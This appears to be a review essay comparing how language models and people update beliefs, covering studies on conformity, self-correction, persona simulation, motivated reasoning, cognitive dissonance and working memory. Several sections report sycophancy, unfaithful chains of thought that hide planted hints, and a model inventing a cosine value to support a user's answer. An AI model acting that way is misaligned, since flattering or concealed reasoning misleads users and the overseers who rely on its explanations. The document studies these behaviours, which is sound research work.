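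Gemma's response to disagreement is less human. It weighed agreement about correctly but overreacted to disagreement, whereas confirmation bias would make agreement count for more than it should. People who receive advice tend to give their own opinion too much weight. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models moved towards an adviser's estimate far more readily than people did, and rarely kept their original one.

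GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement too, but the researchers couldn't check this in o1-preview because OpenAI doesn't provide that model's token probabilities. In the journal version (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran and colleagues report both tendencies in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions.

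Asking a model how confident it is might have given different results. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while the confidence a model states in words more closely measures how ready it is to commit to the answer. So a study that asks a model "How sure are you?" before and after advice may be measuring something other than the probabilities that Bayes' rule updates.

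### Experts, friends and sycophancy

Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user appears to want, without a reason that bears on the truth. One suspected cause is post-training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like agreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have contributed to Gemma's overreaction to disagreement. But they note that sycophancy alone wouldn't make a model stick to its own answer, and would make it respond as strongly to agreement as to disagreement. In their experiment, the user passed on another model's opinion without expressing a preference, so Gemma had little indication of what would please the user.

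To identify sycophancy, we need to know how it would be reasonable to respond to the same message, which depends partly on who is speaking. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested this with four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1. They used 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, which covered reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. The prompt said, for example, that the user had asked nine experts and all had answered "no". For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the group's answer was right.

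The models gave the same wrong answer on 36.5% of the reading questions when all nine experts were wrong, and on 16% when the nine were other language models. The gap was similar for reasoning and ethics, and friends had about as much influence as other models. In a second experiment, one person and one model gave opposite answers. When the person was an expert and the model changed its answer, it moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the collection. When the person was a friend, it more often moved towards the other model. Such changes were fairly rare, at 4% to 13% of answers.

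Following a wrong group, which Bajaj and Tiganj call "harmful conformity", could still be good reasoning, because the models had no way of knowing that the experts' answers were random. For Llama on the reading questions, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by 7.97 on average, compared with 3.70 for nine models and 2.31 for nine friends. If each expert were right 80% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule would give a shift of 9 × 1.39, or about 12.5. By that standard, Llama's shift was too small. But a smaller shift could be justified, because real experts often make the same mistakes and the model also had the passage containing the answer.

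In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer, and many of them went along with the group. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for this: the group's answer is evidence, and disagreeing in public is uncomfortable. Bajaj and Tiganj note that a language model doesn't face embarrassment, so it must conform because of what it learned about whom to trust or because training rewarded deference. Their results fit either explanation. Telling the model that the experts are right only half the time could separate the two, because a model that treats the experts' answers as evidence should then ignore them, while a model that defers to titles should still follow them.

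Changing an answer after an appeal to friendship, as models did when asked about the shape of the Earth, is better evidence of sycophancy because the appeal contains no information about the Earth.

### Asking a model to look again

People often find their own mistakes when they reread their work, without any new evidence. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared how well people and models do this. Paid participants and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could change it. In one task they guessed a reviewer's score out of ten from a film review, and in another they picked which of four explanations best matched a given answer to a maths question. The third task was about the timing of events.

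On average, people improved on all three tasks. Their accuracy on the maths questions rose from 83% to 88%, while Claude's fell from 82.9% to 81.5% and the other models' hardly changed. Every model got worse on the film reviews.

People had more room to improve on the film reviews, because their average squared error before revision was 2.43, while no model's was above 2.01. After revision, people's average fell to 2.00, about the same as the models'. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because people and Claude started with the same accuracy.

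The models did recognize many of their mistakes in maths. They were between 3 and 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. They had more trouble finding the right answer. When the researchers told them that an answer was wrong, Llama and Mistral chose the right one only about 17% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three remaining options. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 41%.

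Tao and colleagues explain the failure by saying that rereading an answer gives the model no new information about the question, so revising it amounts to answering again. They also point out that revision in AGM starts with information that conflicts with what one believes, and a request to look again contains none. This can't be the full explanation, because the people received no new information either and still improved. Someone can find a mistake by adding up the same column of figures again. The instructions may partly explain why the models' second attempt didn't help. They asked for only one or two sentences of explanation, which leaves most models little room for a chain of thought.

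The instructions also described the earlier answer as another annotator's, apparently even when the participant had written it. A person might recognize her own answer and remember her doubts about it, but a model starting afresh can't, and we have seen how much this label can matter to a model. The instruction to "agree or disagree" also invited changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise film ratings only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. The study is good evidence that a bare request to reconsider, such as "Are you sure?", is a poor way to improve a model's answers, but weaker evidence about whether models can correct themselves.

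### Simulating someone else's change of mind

How a language model changes its own answers may be a poor guide to how well it predicts other people's changes of mind. A stubborn woman, for example, may know that her gullible neighbour will believe an advertisement. The ability to predict such changes matters to social scientists because some of them now use language models in place of participants. Four studies from 2026 compared models' predictions with what real people had done, and their results differ on whether models predict too much change or too little.

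Pohl and colleagues had 391 people in the UK state their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and state their views again. Six models then role-played each of these people, using a prompt that described the person and gave their original view. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts.

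For five of the six models, the simulated views showed no significant lean in either direction. Individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. Most people changed their views little, so predicting no change for anyone might also have worked quite well. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had essentially no relation to the participants' rankings. When the models had to guess participants' original views from traits such as age, education and personality, they got both the original and the final views wrong.

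Proma and colleagues compared 12 models with 341 people on a similar task. The people rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, then saw other participants' ratings. Most models changed their ratings more than people did and followed the group more closely. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between how far others' views were from its own and how far it moved was 0.49, compared with 0.32 for people.

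Wali and Tayyab used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought together 526 American voters to discuss policy. Afterwards, participants were slightly less hostile towards the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab had language models play these voters and read balanced briefings. Hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, about five to seven times the human change. It barely changed with DeepSeek V3. With GPT-5.1 it rose by 0.50 points, which looks like the backfire effect and is the opposite of what happened with the human participants.

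Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models follow a stereotype of the voter instead of reasoning about the briefing. In a control experiment, they replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility still fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. A good part of Gemini's change may therefore have nothing to do with the arguments, since reading any long text before the question might have been enough. The human participants also spent the event talking to each other, which a briefing can't reproduce.

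*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) draws on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that change their mind. Eight models read 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and judged each reply separately in the role of the poster. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by accepting replies that hadn't. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new, but models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. All eight models were harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers.

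The studies disagree partly because they define excessive change differently, and partly because their setups differ. Pohl and colleagues found that simulations can change their answers too often and still change them too little each time. They gave their models the person's original view just before asking for the new one, which may have kept the new answers close to it. Wali and Tayyab asked the two questions separately, so their models had no earlier answer to stay close to. But models differ even within a single study, so a researcher couldn't correct for the problem with a uniform adjustment, such as halving every simulated change.

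An assistant that talks to the same user for months also has to keep track of what the user currently believes. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) distinguish a user who changes her mind because of new evidence from one whose beliefs drift because the assistant keeps nudging her. They tested seven models on simulated series of 10 to 50 conversations. Models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while models that kept to the facts tended to miss real changes of mind.

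### Changing beliefs by training

In all these experiments the weights stayed the same, so any change in a model's beliefs was confined to one conversation. A belief that comes from training can appear in every later conversation, and training can produce it without giving the model any reason to accept it.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a hypothesis drawn from Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that people's beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable, shape what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. He called these "core beliefs", a term also used for beliefs we could not give up without revising many others. The researchers trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on a few hundred brief reactions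 to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

They then gave the models descriptions of other situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief, and checked to which reply each model assigned the highest probability. The questions included kinds of response that the training had not covered, such as how to cope with a problem or whom to blame for it. On these, models chose the reply that matched their training an average of 16.7% of the time before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterward.

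The training seems to have changed specific beliefs rather than just making the models gloomier or more cheerful. A model trained on "incapable" moved further towards "incapable" than towards the other negative beliefs, and the same was true of every belief except "unlovable", where "worthless" rose more. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The change also affected a different task, answering factual questions. Models trained on "incapable" were about three to six times as likely as models trained on "capable" to answer "I don't know" to questions they could answer correctly.

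When the researchers described the belief in the prompt, the model's preference for matching replies largely disappeared once they controlled for how similar each reply was to the description. But after training, the preference remained when they applied the same kind of control.

That is good evidence that training changed more than the wording of the replies. The change partly meets the working definition of belief used here, because it affects a range of answers and at least some behaviour. It is less clear whether it is a belief about the self. Wu and colleagues also asked the models about other people, including someone called Jordan who wasn't in the training data, and judgements about Jordan changed by about as much as judgements about the model. A person who feels incapable doesn't usually conclude that other people are incapable too. The network may have learned to portray people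 in general this way.

The persona selection model would predict much of this, since a few hundred timid reactions are evidence that the Assistant is a timid character. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies and 11.2 points when the same sentences were examples on a therapy worksheet. Worksheet examples are weaker evidence about the Assistant's character. But about half of the effect remained, so a developer can't make such sentences harmless just by labelling them as examples.

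Nobody gave these models any argument or evidence that they were incapable, so they had nothing to evaluate. In this respect, the experiment is more like raising a child on constant discouragement than changing an adult's mind.

Model editing is more selective. It alters the weights to change one fact, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. The edited model should then also give the right country and time zone for the headquarters, and its answers about other companies should stay the same. Myakala and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who argue that current methods do neither reliably enough. Similarly, once Maria accepts that the museum is open today, she has to work out which of her other beliefs must change and which can stay. Changing one fact in a network doesn't settle which others must change.

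## Motivated reasoning

People who hope that something is true can read all the evidence and still conclude that it is, because they look harder for faults in the evidence against it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda's standard account, from 1990, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular answer. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who endorse their party's policy because they want to agree with its leaders, regardless of the arguments.

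Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion they want if they can't. But the goal affects what goes into the case. In one experiment, students who had learned that extraverts do better at university tended to think first of times when they had been outgoing. In another, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men, who had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference.

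An honest mistake, past experience or a lie can look like motivated reasoning. Suppose Tom buys a used car, then reads a survey in which 200 owners report frequent gearbox failures. He says that 200 owners are too few to prove anything. He may have misjudged how much a sample of that size can show, in which case he would say the same about a survey that praised the car. He may have owned three cars of the same make that never broke down, in which case he would have doubted the survey just as much before he bought this one. He may be lying because he hopes to sell the car to the person he is talking to, in which case he wouldn't be surprised if the gearbox failed. Or his reasoning may be motivated, in which case he believes what he says only because he has just spent his savings on the car, and he would have accepted a survey of 200 satisfied owners.

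In terms of Bayes' rule, Tom's good experience with the make raises his prior log-odds, while motivated reasoning makes the weight he gives the survey depend on whether he welcomes its result. However, his experience can also give him a fair reason to distrust a survey that contradicts it, so uneven weighing doesn't prove that he has a motive. To show a motive, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing what they know. The caffeine experiment came close to this by comparing women with men.

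### What a model could have in place of a motive

For a language model's reasoning to be motivated, something would have to favour a conclusion for reasons unrelated to its truth and affect how the model treats the evidence. One candidate is a disposition from training, such as sycophancy. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites work by Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll on motivated reasoning that reinforcement learning produced in models' chains of thought. A disposition from training would be the closest match to a human motive because it would last from one conversation to the next.

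A prompt can also assign the model a persona, such as a loyal Republican. The character then has a motive, but the network may still be reasoning well. It could work out what the evidence shows and then write the mistaken answer that the character would give.

The third candidate is a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is A. This is the weakest of the three, since an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that says it is following the expert is taking advice. The behavior looks more like motivated reasoning if the model follows the hint but argues for A as though it had worked out the answer from the question alone.

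### Party loyalty

Pate and colleagues repeated four political experiments with ten language models. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total. They call the models "base" only because the prompt gave them no persona. The models included ordinary assistants such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 US energy law, and most were told which parties supported it. The experimenters told some of them they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to create a directional goal. They told others they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to create an accuracy goal. The first group moved towards their party's position, but the second didn't. In another experiment, people read arguments about oil drilling or about the DREAM Act, a bill on young immigrants. They followed their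 party only when the text described the parties as polarized.

Pate and colleagues compared how models' and people's average opinions varied across the conditions of each experiment. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists rank the conditions in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Only 3 of the 22 comparisons showed a significant positive correlation. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Ignoring ties, the model put about three quarters of the pairs of conditions in the same order as people did. On drilling and the DREAM Act, the same model's correlation was −0.26.

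The models were somewhat better at rating the strength of arguments. In the drilling and DREAM Act experiment, the ratings of six of the seven models that gave enough answers correlated significantly with people's ratings, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.52. In an experiment on tax cuts and education, no model's ratings correlated significantly with people's.

Many comparisons were impossible because the models declined to give opinions. Only three of the ten answered often enough in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer often enough in any. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku declined mainly when the prompt was meant to create a directional goal. The motivational wording thus affected whether this model answered, which has no clear parallel in the human results.

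These failures are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than they seem. A person asked to justify her party affiliation already has one, but an assistant without a persona doesn't, so the instruction may have given it no goal. The correlations also cover conditions that differ in topic and argument strength, so a model could score badly for reasons unrelated to motives. A more direct measure would be how much further a model moves towards a party when the text calls the parties polarized.

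Saloni Dash and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They assigned models personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender, and reported humanlike motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues also gave some of their models the demographic traits of participants in one experiment, and still found no match. But that experiment is a poor test of whether a partisan persona produces partisan reasoning. It was about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and its directional condition used text that cast doubt on the science, so a reader who became less supportive may just have been responding to what looked like evidence.

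The models didn't reliably show even the same behaviour as people without a persona. Assigning a persona can apparently produce some of that behaviour, but the motive belongs to the character. Researchers could test whether the network itself misjudges the evidence by giving a partisan character a table of figures that it misreads, and checking whether the activations still contain the correct reading. If they do, the network is portraying the character's bias and has not misread the figures itself.

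### Planted hints

Hints make a cleaner experiment because researchers can ask the same question with and without one. Mirtaheri and Belkin did this with three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once for each option, with a hint pointing to it.

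Mirtaheri and Belkin classify a model's responses by comparing its answers to a question with and without a hint. When the hint points to B, a response is "motivated" if the model switches from A to B, "resistant" if it stays with A, and "aligned" if it chooses B both with and without the hint. Motivated and aligned responses can look identical, since in both the model chooses B and gives reasons for it.

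They used three kinds of hint. One was a statement that an expert favoured an option. Another was a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked an option as correct. For the third, they wrote an answer into the conversation as though the model had already given it, then had the user ask the model to explain its reasoning. The third kind produced the most switches and the tags the fewest. Models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra.

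The word "motivated" fits some of these hints better than others. A tag that marks B as correct is evidence for B, just as an expert's opinion would be. The planted earlier answer is closer to a motive, because the model's only reason to favour it is that the model supposedly gave it, and other experiments have found that models favour answers they appear to have given. But asking a model to explain an answer is close to asking it to defend that answer, so in some of these cases the model may have switched because it was doing what it was asked.

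The responses look like rationalization because the chain of thought leaves out what actually determined the answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought unfaithful. In one case, Qwen chose A on a science question, then switched to B when a tag marked B as correct, and argued for B without mentioning the tag. Earlier studies that Mirtaheri and Belkin cite found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often failed to mention misleading hints.

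For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded chains of thought that mentioned the hint, then trained classifiers on the models' activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers predicted motivated responses with scores between 0.65 and 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5. At this stage, they distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole chain of thought. Classifiers that used activations from the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano, although only slightly for Llama.

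Another set of classifiers predicted which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen, on general knowledge questions with an expert's hint, their accuracy in one middle layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end.

The hinted option was easy to identify at the end whether or not the model had followed the hint, so its presence there doesn't show that it determined the answer. It therefore doesn't establish that the model decides to follow the hint, writes an argument that ignores it, and then returns to it for the answer.

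The early predictions also have a simpler explanation. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint on a question it finds hard, so a classifier could predict the switch by detecting uncertainty. Predictions made at the end of the reasoning have a similar problem. Because every option got a hint, most hints pointed to wrong answers. If a model usually knows the right answer, its aligned responses will mostly follow correct hints and its motivated ones will mostly follow wrong hints. A classifier could then do well by detecting whether the hinted option was correct, without detecting anything like a motive. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their classifiers rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

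Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a more direct example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, which the model couldn't do without a calculator. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The researchers traced the steps inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8.

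Inventing a cosine to support the user's answer isn't reasonable, even if trusting that answer may be. The answer was already in place as the conclusion and shaped the argument for it, so it had part of the functional role of a directional goal. Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments show the same behaviour in many more cases, but they don't establish that the user's answer has this role. They also cite research in which models appeared to work out the answers to multi-step arithmetic problems as they went along, so we shouldn't assume that all written reasoning works backwards from a conclusion.

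### Cognitive dissonance

People are sometimes motivated to make their attitudes fit what they have already done. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an extremely boring task and then tell the next participant that it was fun. They paid some students $1 for this and others $20. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, saying something you don't believe is uncomfortable unless you have a good excuse. The students paid $20 had that excuse, while those paid $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

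Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people work out their own attitudes by looking at their behaviour, much as an observer would. On his account, someone who praises a task for only $1 concludes that they probably liked it, without needing to feel any discomfort first.

Psychologists often study cognitive dissonance by having people write an essay against their own view. The theory predicts that their attitude will move towards the essay if they feel they chose to write it, and hardly at all if someone made them. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions, such as how good a leader he was. The prompt described the rating as an unrelated task and asked the model to ignore the essay and rely on its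 broad knowledge.

In the main experiment of 900 conversations, some prompts demanded a particular essay. Others said the model could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, and higher numbers are more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
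| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Compared with writing the control essay, praising Putin raised the model's rating of him by 0.95 without a choice and by 1.24 with one. Criticizing him lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Both shifts were about a third larger when the model was offered a choice.

Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that a favourable essay in the context window could make later text more favourable too, but argue that this effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality didn't explain the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, but say this is probably a kind of mimicry and isn't evidence of consciousness.

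The paper describes the effects as far larger than any found in humans. That comparison is misleading because the paper divides the change in rating by the spread of the ratings. This spread is probably much smaller across repeated conversations with one model than across a group of people, so even a modest change can look very large.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first, simpler version of the experiment three times and varied who had written the essay. GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of the essay whether or not the model had written it. Dissonance can't explain this, because nobody needs to justify an essay that someone else wrote. They add that irrelevant features of a prompt can affect a model's answers in large and strange ways, so an effect of the word "choose" is less surprising.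 Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and that new data invalidate the criticism.

The authorship result is a good explanation of the basic shift, which was already about three quarters of its full size when the model had no choice, but it doesn't explain why choice added the rest. A 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris suggests one possibility. Students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real opinions. They thought the writers believed what they had written, especially if the writers had chosen their side, but to some extent even if they had been assigned it.

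GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern. One explanation is that the network uses the Assistant's earlier lines as evidence about the Assistant, as a reader would, and an essay the Assistant chose to write is better evidence than one it had to write. This is close to Bem's theory and involves no need to be consistent. We could test it by telling the model that a stranger had either chosen or been ordered to write the essay, and asking it to predict the stranger's rating of Putin. If choice affects that prediction about as much as it affected GPT-4o's own ratings, the original result doesn't require a sense of self.

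The model may also have learned from descriptions of the experiments themselves. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran five other classic psychology experiments on models, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. In a version of Solomon Asch's line-judging task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group's wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Replacing the lines with invented symbols reduced this to 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

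Lehr and colleagues didn't name dissonance in their prompt, but they used the standard instruction from human experiments. Bose didn't test whether a model can recognize an experiment from its set-up alone, so it would be worth repeating Lehr and colleagues' study with an unfamiliar politician and a new way of offering the choice.

In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of the essay experiment by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People's attitudes moved towards the essays they had written, but not significantly further when they had a choice. In this respect, GPT-4o fit the theory better than these participants did, which is another reason to suspect that it was drawing on textbook knowledge.

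In the GPT-4o experiments, the model behaved similarly to people in the classic studies, at least when it wrote the essay itself. The experiments don't show that inconsistency plays the same role in the model as dissonance is supposed to play in people. In a 1974 study, people who could blame their tension on a pill changed their attitudes less, which suggests that discomfort was part of the cause. Nobody has identified a state in GPT-4o that inconsistency produces and a change of attitude relieves.

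Lehr and colleagues also use the model to draw a conclusion about people. They argue that because GPT-4o learned from text, language must be enough to transmit the tendency towards consistency, though it can't be necessary, since studies have found similar effects in monkeys and rats. But the text may have taught the model how people are supposed to behave after writing an essay, without passing on whatever makes them behave that way. It is safer to infer only that if a system can produce this pattern without discomfort, finding the pattern in people isn't enough to show that discomfort causes it. Psychologists need separate evidence for that, like the experiment with the pill.

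## Short-term and long-term memory

When developers want an assistant to use a new fact, they usually put it in the context window instead of changing the weights. Human short-term memory is a poor guide to the window, and the weights match only part of human long-term memory. Yet people often call the window the model's short-term memory and the weights its long-term memory, and expect them to behave like the human kinds.

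### What people can hold in mind

Someone who multiplies 23 by 4 in her head has to remember 80 while she works out 12, then add the two. Psychologists call the store she uses working memory. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 account, a "central executive" directs attention and controls two small stores, one for images and one for sounds. People refresh the store for sounds by silently repeating words. In 2000 Baddeley added a third store, the episodic buffer, which combines information from the other two with information from long-term memory.

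George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. An item can be a chunk, which is a group of smaller items, so the letters FBICIA are two items for someone who knows both agencies and six for someone who doesn't. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four chunks when people can't rehearse or group what they hear.

People also lose these items quickly. In a 1959 experiment by Lloyd and Margaret Peterson, people heard three consonants and then counted backwards in threes. After 18 seconds they could recall the consonants only about one time in ten. Much of this loss seems to come from interference, in which people mix up the current letters with earlier ones, rather than from decay. A later study found that people forgot very little on their first attempt, when they had no earlier letters to confuse them with.

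### Why a large window is not a large working memory

A context window can hold far more than four chunks, and it holds them exactly, whereas people usually forget the wording of a sentence well before its meaning (Ulakci, *Towards a psychology of machines*, 2025). In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026), Zahn and Chana filled Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window with facts about how strongly various drugs inhibit various proteins. The model gave the right value every time, whether the window contained 10 facts or 7,000. It also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts that were easy to confuse, such as the values for one drug and two different proteins. But a large window doesn't guarantee this accuracy, as GPT-4o's score fell to zero at 3,000 facts.

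Text in the context window doesn't fade. The first message of a chat is as exact after three hours as after three seconds, and it stays until the software removes it. The window's limit is abrupt. A request containing 8,000 facts was too long for Claude and failed before the model could process any of it.

People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and for a while models seemed to have a similar weakness. Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt, an effect that became known as "lost in the middle". Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, still cite it as a general limitation, but Zahn and Chana found no sign of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a newer model but also an easier task, since each of their questions had one clearly labelled answer, while the earlier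 study used passages of ordinary prose. The problem may therefore remain for long reports or novels, but their result shows that we can no longer assume a model will miss something because it is in the middle.

Even a million-token context window that worked perfectly would differ from human working memory in kind, not just in size. A lawyer with a case file of several thousand pages open on her desk can look up any line in it, but when she compares two witnesses' stories, she keeps in mind only a few points she has picked out as relevant. The context window is like the file. If a model has anything like the few points she keeps in mind, it must be in the activations or in the reasoning text the model writes.

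Finding facts and combining them are also separate abilities. Zahn and Chana report only 31.6% accuracy on questions that required combining several facts, even with all the facts in the context window.

Khan and Lipizzi describe a common way of applying Baddeley's account, in which the model is the central executive and the window is its buffer. The executive is harder to match than the buffer. A person can decide to remember a phone number, ignore a conversation nearby, and stop keeping the number in mind once she has dialled it. A network's attention layers also give some tokens more weight than others, but the model can't delete a token from the window, and it normally adds to the window only by writing. So one way to test for active control is to ask a model to remember something it hasn't written down.

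### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that models can't do this. They told 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. After a reply confirming that the model had done so, they asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4. They asked each model about each of the ten numbers 200 times, in separate conversations.

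A model that picks a number and answers honestly should say yes to one of the ten questions and no to the other nine. Whichever numbers it tends to pick, the proportions of yes answers should therefore add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For seven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sum was 0 because they never answered yes. "No" is the safest guess about any single number, so a model that only predicts a plausible answer would tend to answer no every time. Models that did answer yes favoured 7, as people also do.

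A sum close to 1 doesn't prove that a model has a number in mind. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but it scored 2.18 when the researchers changed the range to 1–3. It was therefore often answering yes to more than one of the three numbers. With a range of 1–20, it scored 0.08.

Huang and colleagues also adapted a magic trick. They told models to think of four numbers, then copy, shuffle and discard them without writing them down, setting one aside in the process. If the steps are followed correctly, the last number left always matches the one set aside. Most models named a matching pair in fewer than 6% of trials without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 named one in all 150 trials when it used a chain of thought.

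Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed the guessing game, with a sum of 0.64. The difference probably comes from when it could reason. In the trick, it could wait for the final question, then make up four numbers and carry out all the steps in its chain of thought. In the guessing game, the reply that it had thought of a number was a fixed sentence, apparently supplied by the researchers, so the model had no earlier chain of thought in which to choose one. It could reason only after it was asked about a specific number.

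In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models each host games of Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A consistent host would say yes only to the word it revealed.

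The models were consistent in 2% to 12% of games when the software discarded their reasoning after each turn, and in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning but hid it from the player. A short private note that the model rewrote on every turn worked about as well for three of the four models and took up roughly a tenth of the space. Four existing memory systems didn't help, because they saved what was in the conversation, which didn't include the secret word.

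Keeping the reasoning helped less in a game where the model played a patient with a secret illness. Consistency ranged from 16% to 82%, and the lowest-scoring model, Qwen3 32B, often named the illness outright.

Huang and colleagues regard hidden reasoning text as a workaround, not as working memory. They compare it to a calculator, which makes sums easy without teaching arithmetic. But people also hold words in mind by silently repeating them, so a hidden sentence such as "my word is jazz" has a similar role. The main difference is that inner speech fades within seconds unless it is repeated, while the hidden sentence stays unchanged.

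Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model can't keep a fixed secret if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses A. The right answer is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz". But the model receives the same text whichever word is the secret, so its answer has the same probabilities in both cases and can't be reliably right in both.

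This proves less than it appears to, because it assumes that the same text could go with either secret. A model that chose "jazz" every time it received this opening could work the word out afresh on each turn and never contradict itself. GPT-4o came close to this in Huang and colleagues' study. When they reduced the randomness in its answers, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations, to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to anything else. Most players would conclude that it was thinking of 7. But a person can easily pick 7 today and 4 tomorrow after hearing exactly the same words, and such a model can't.

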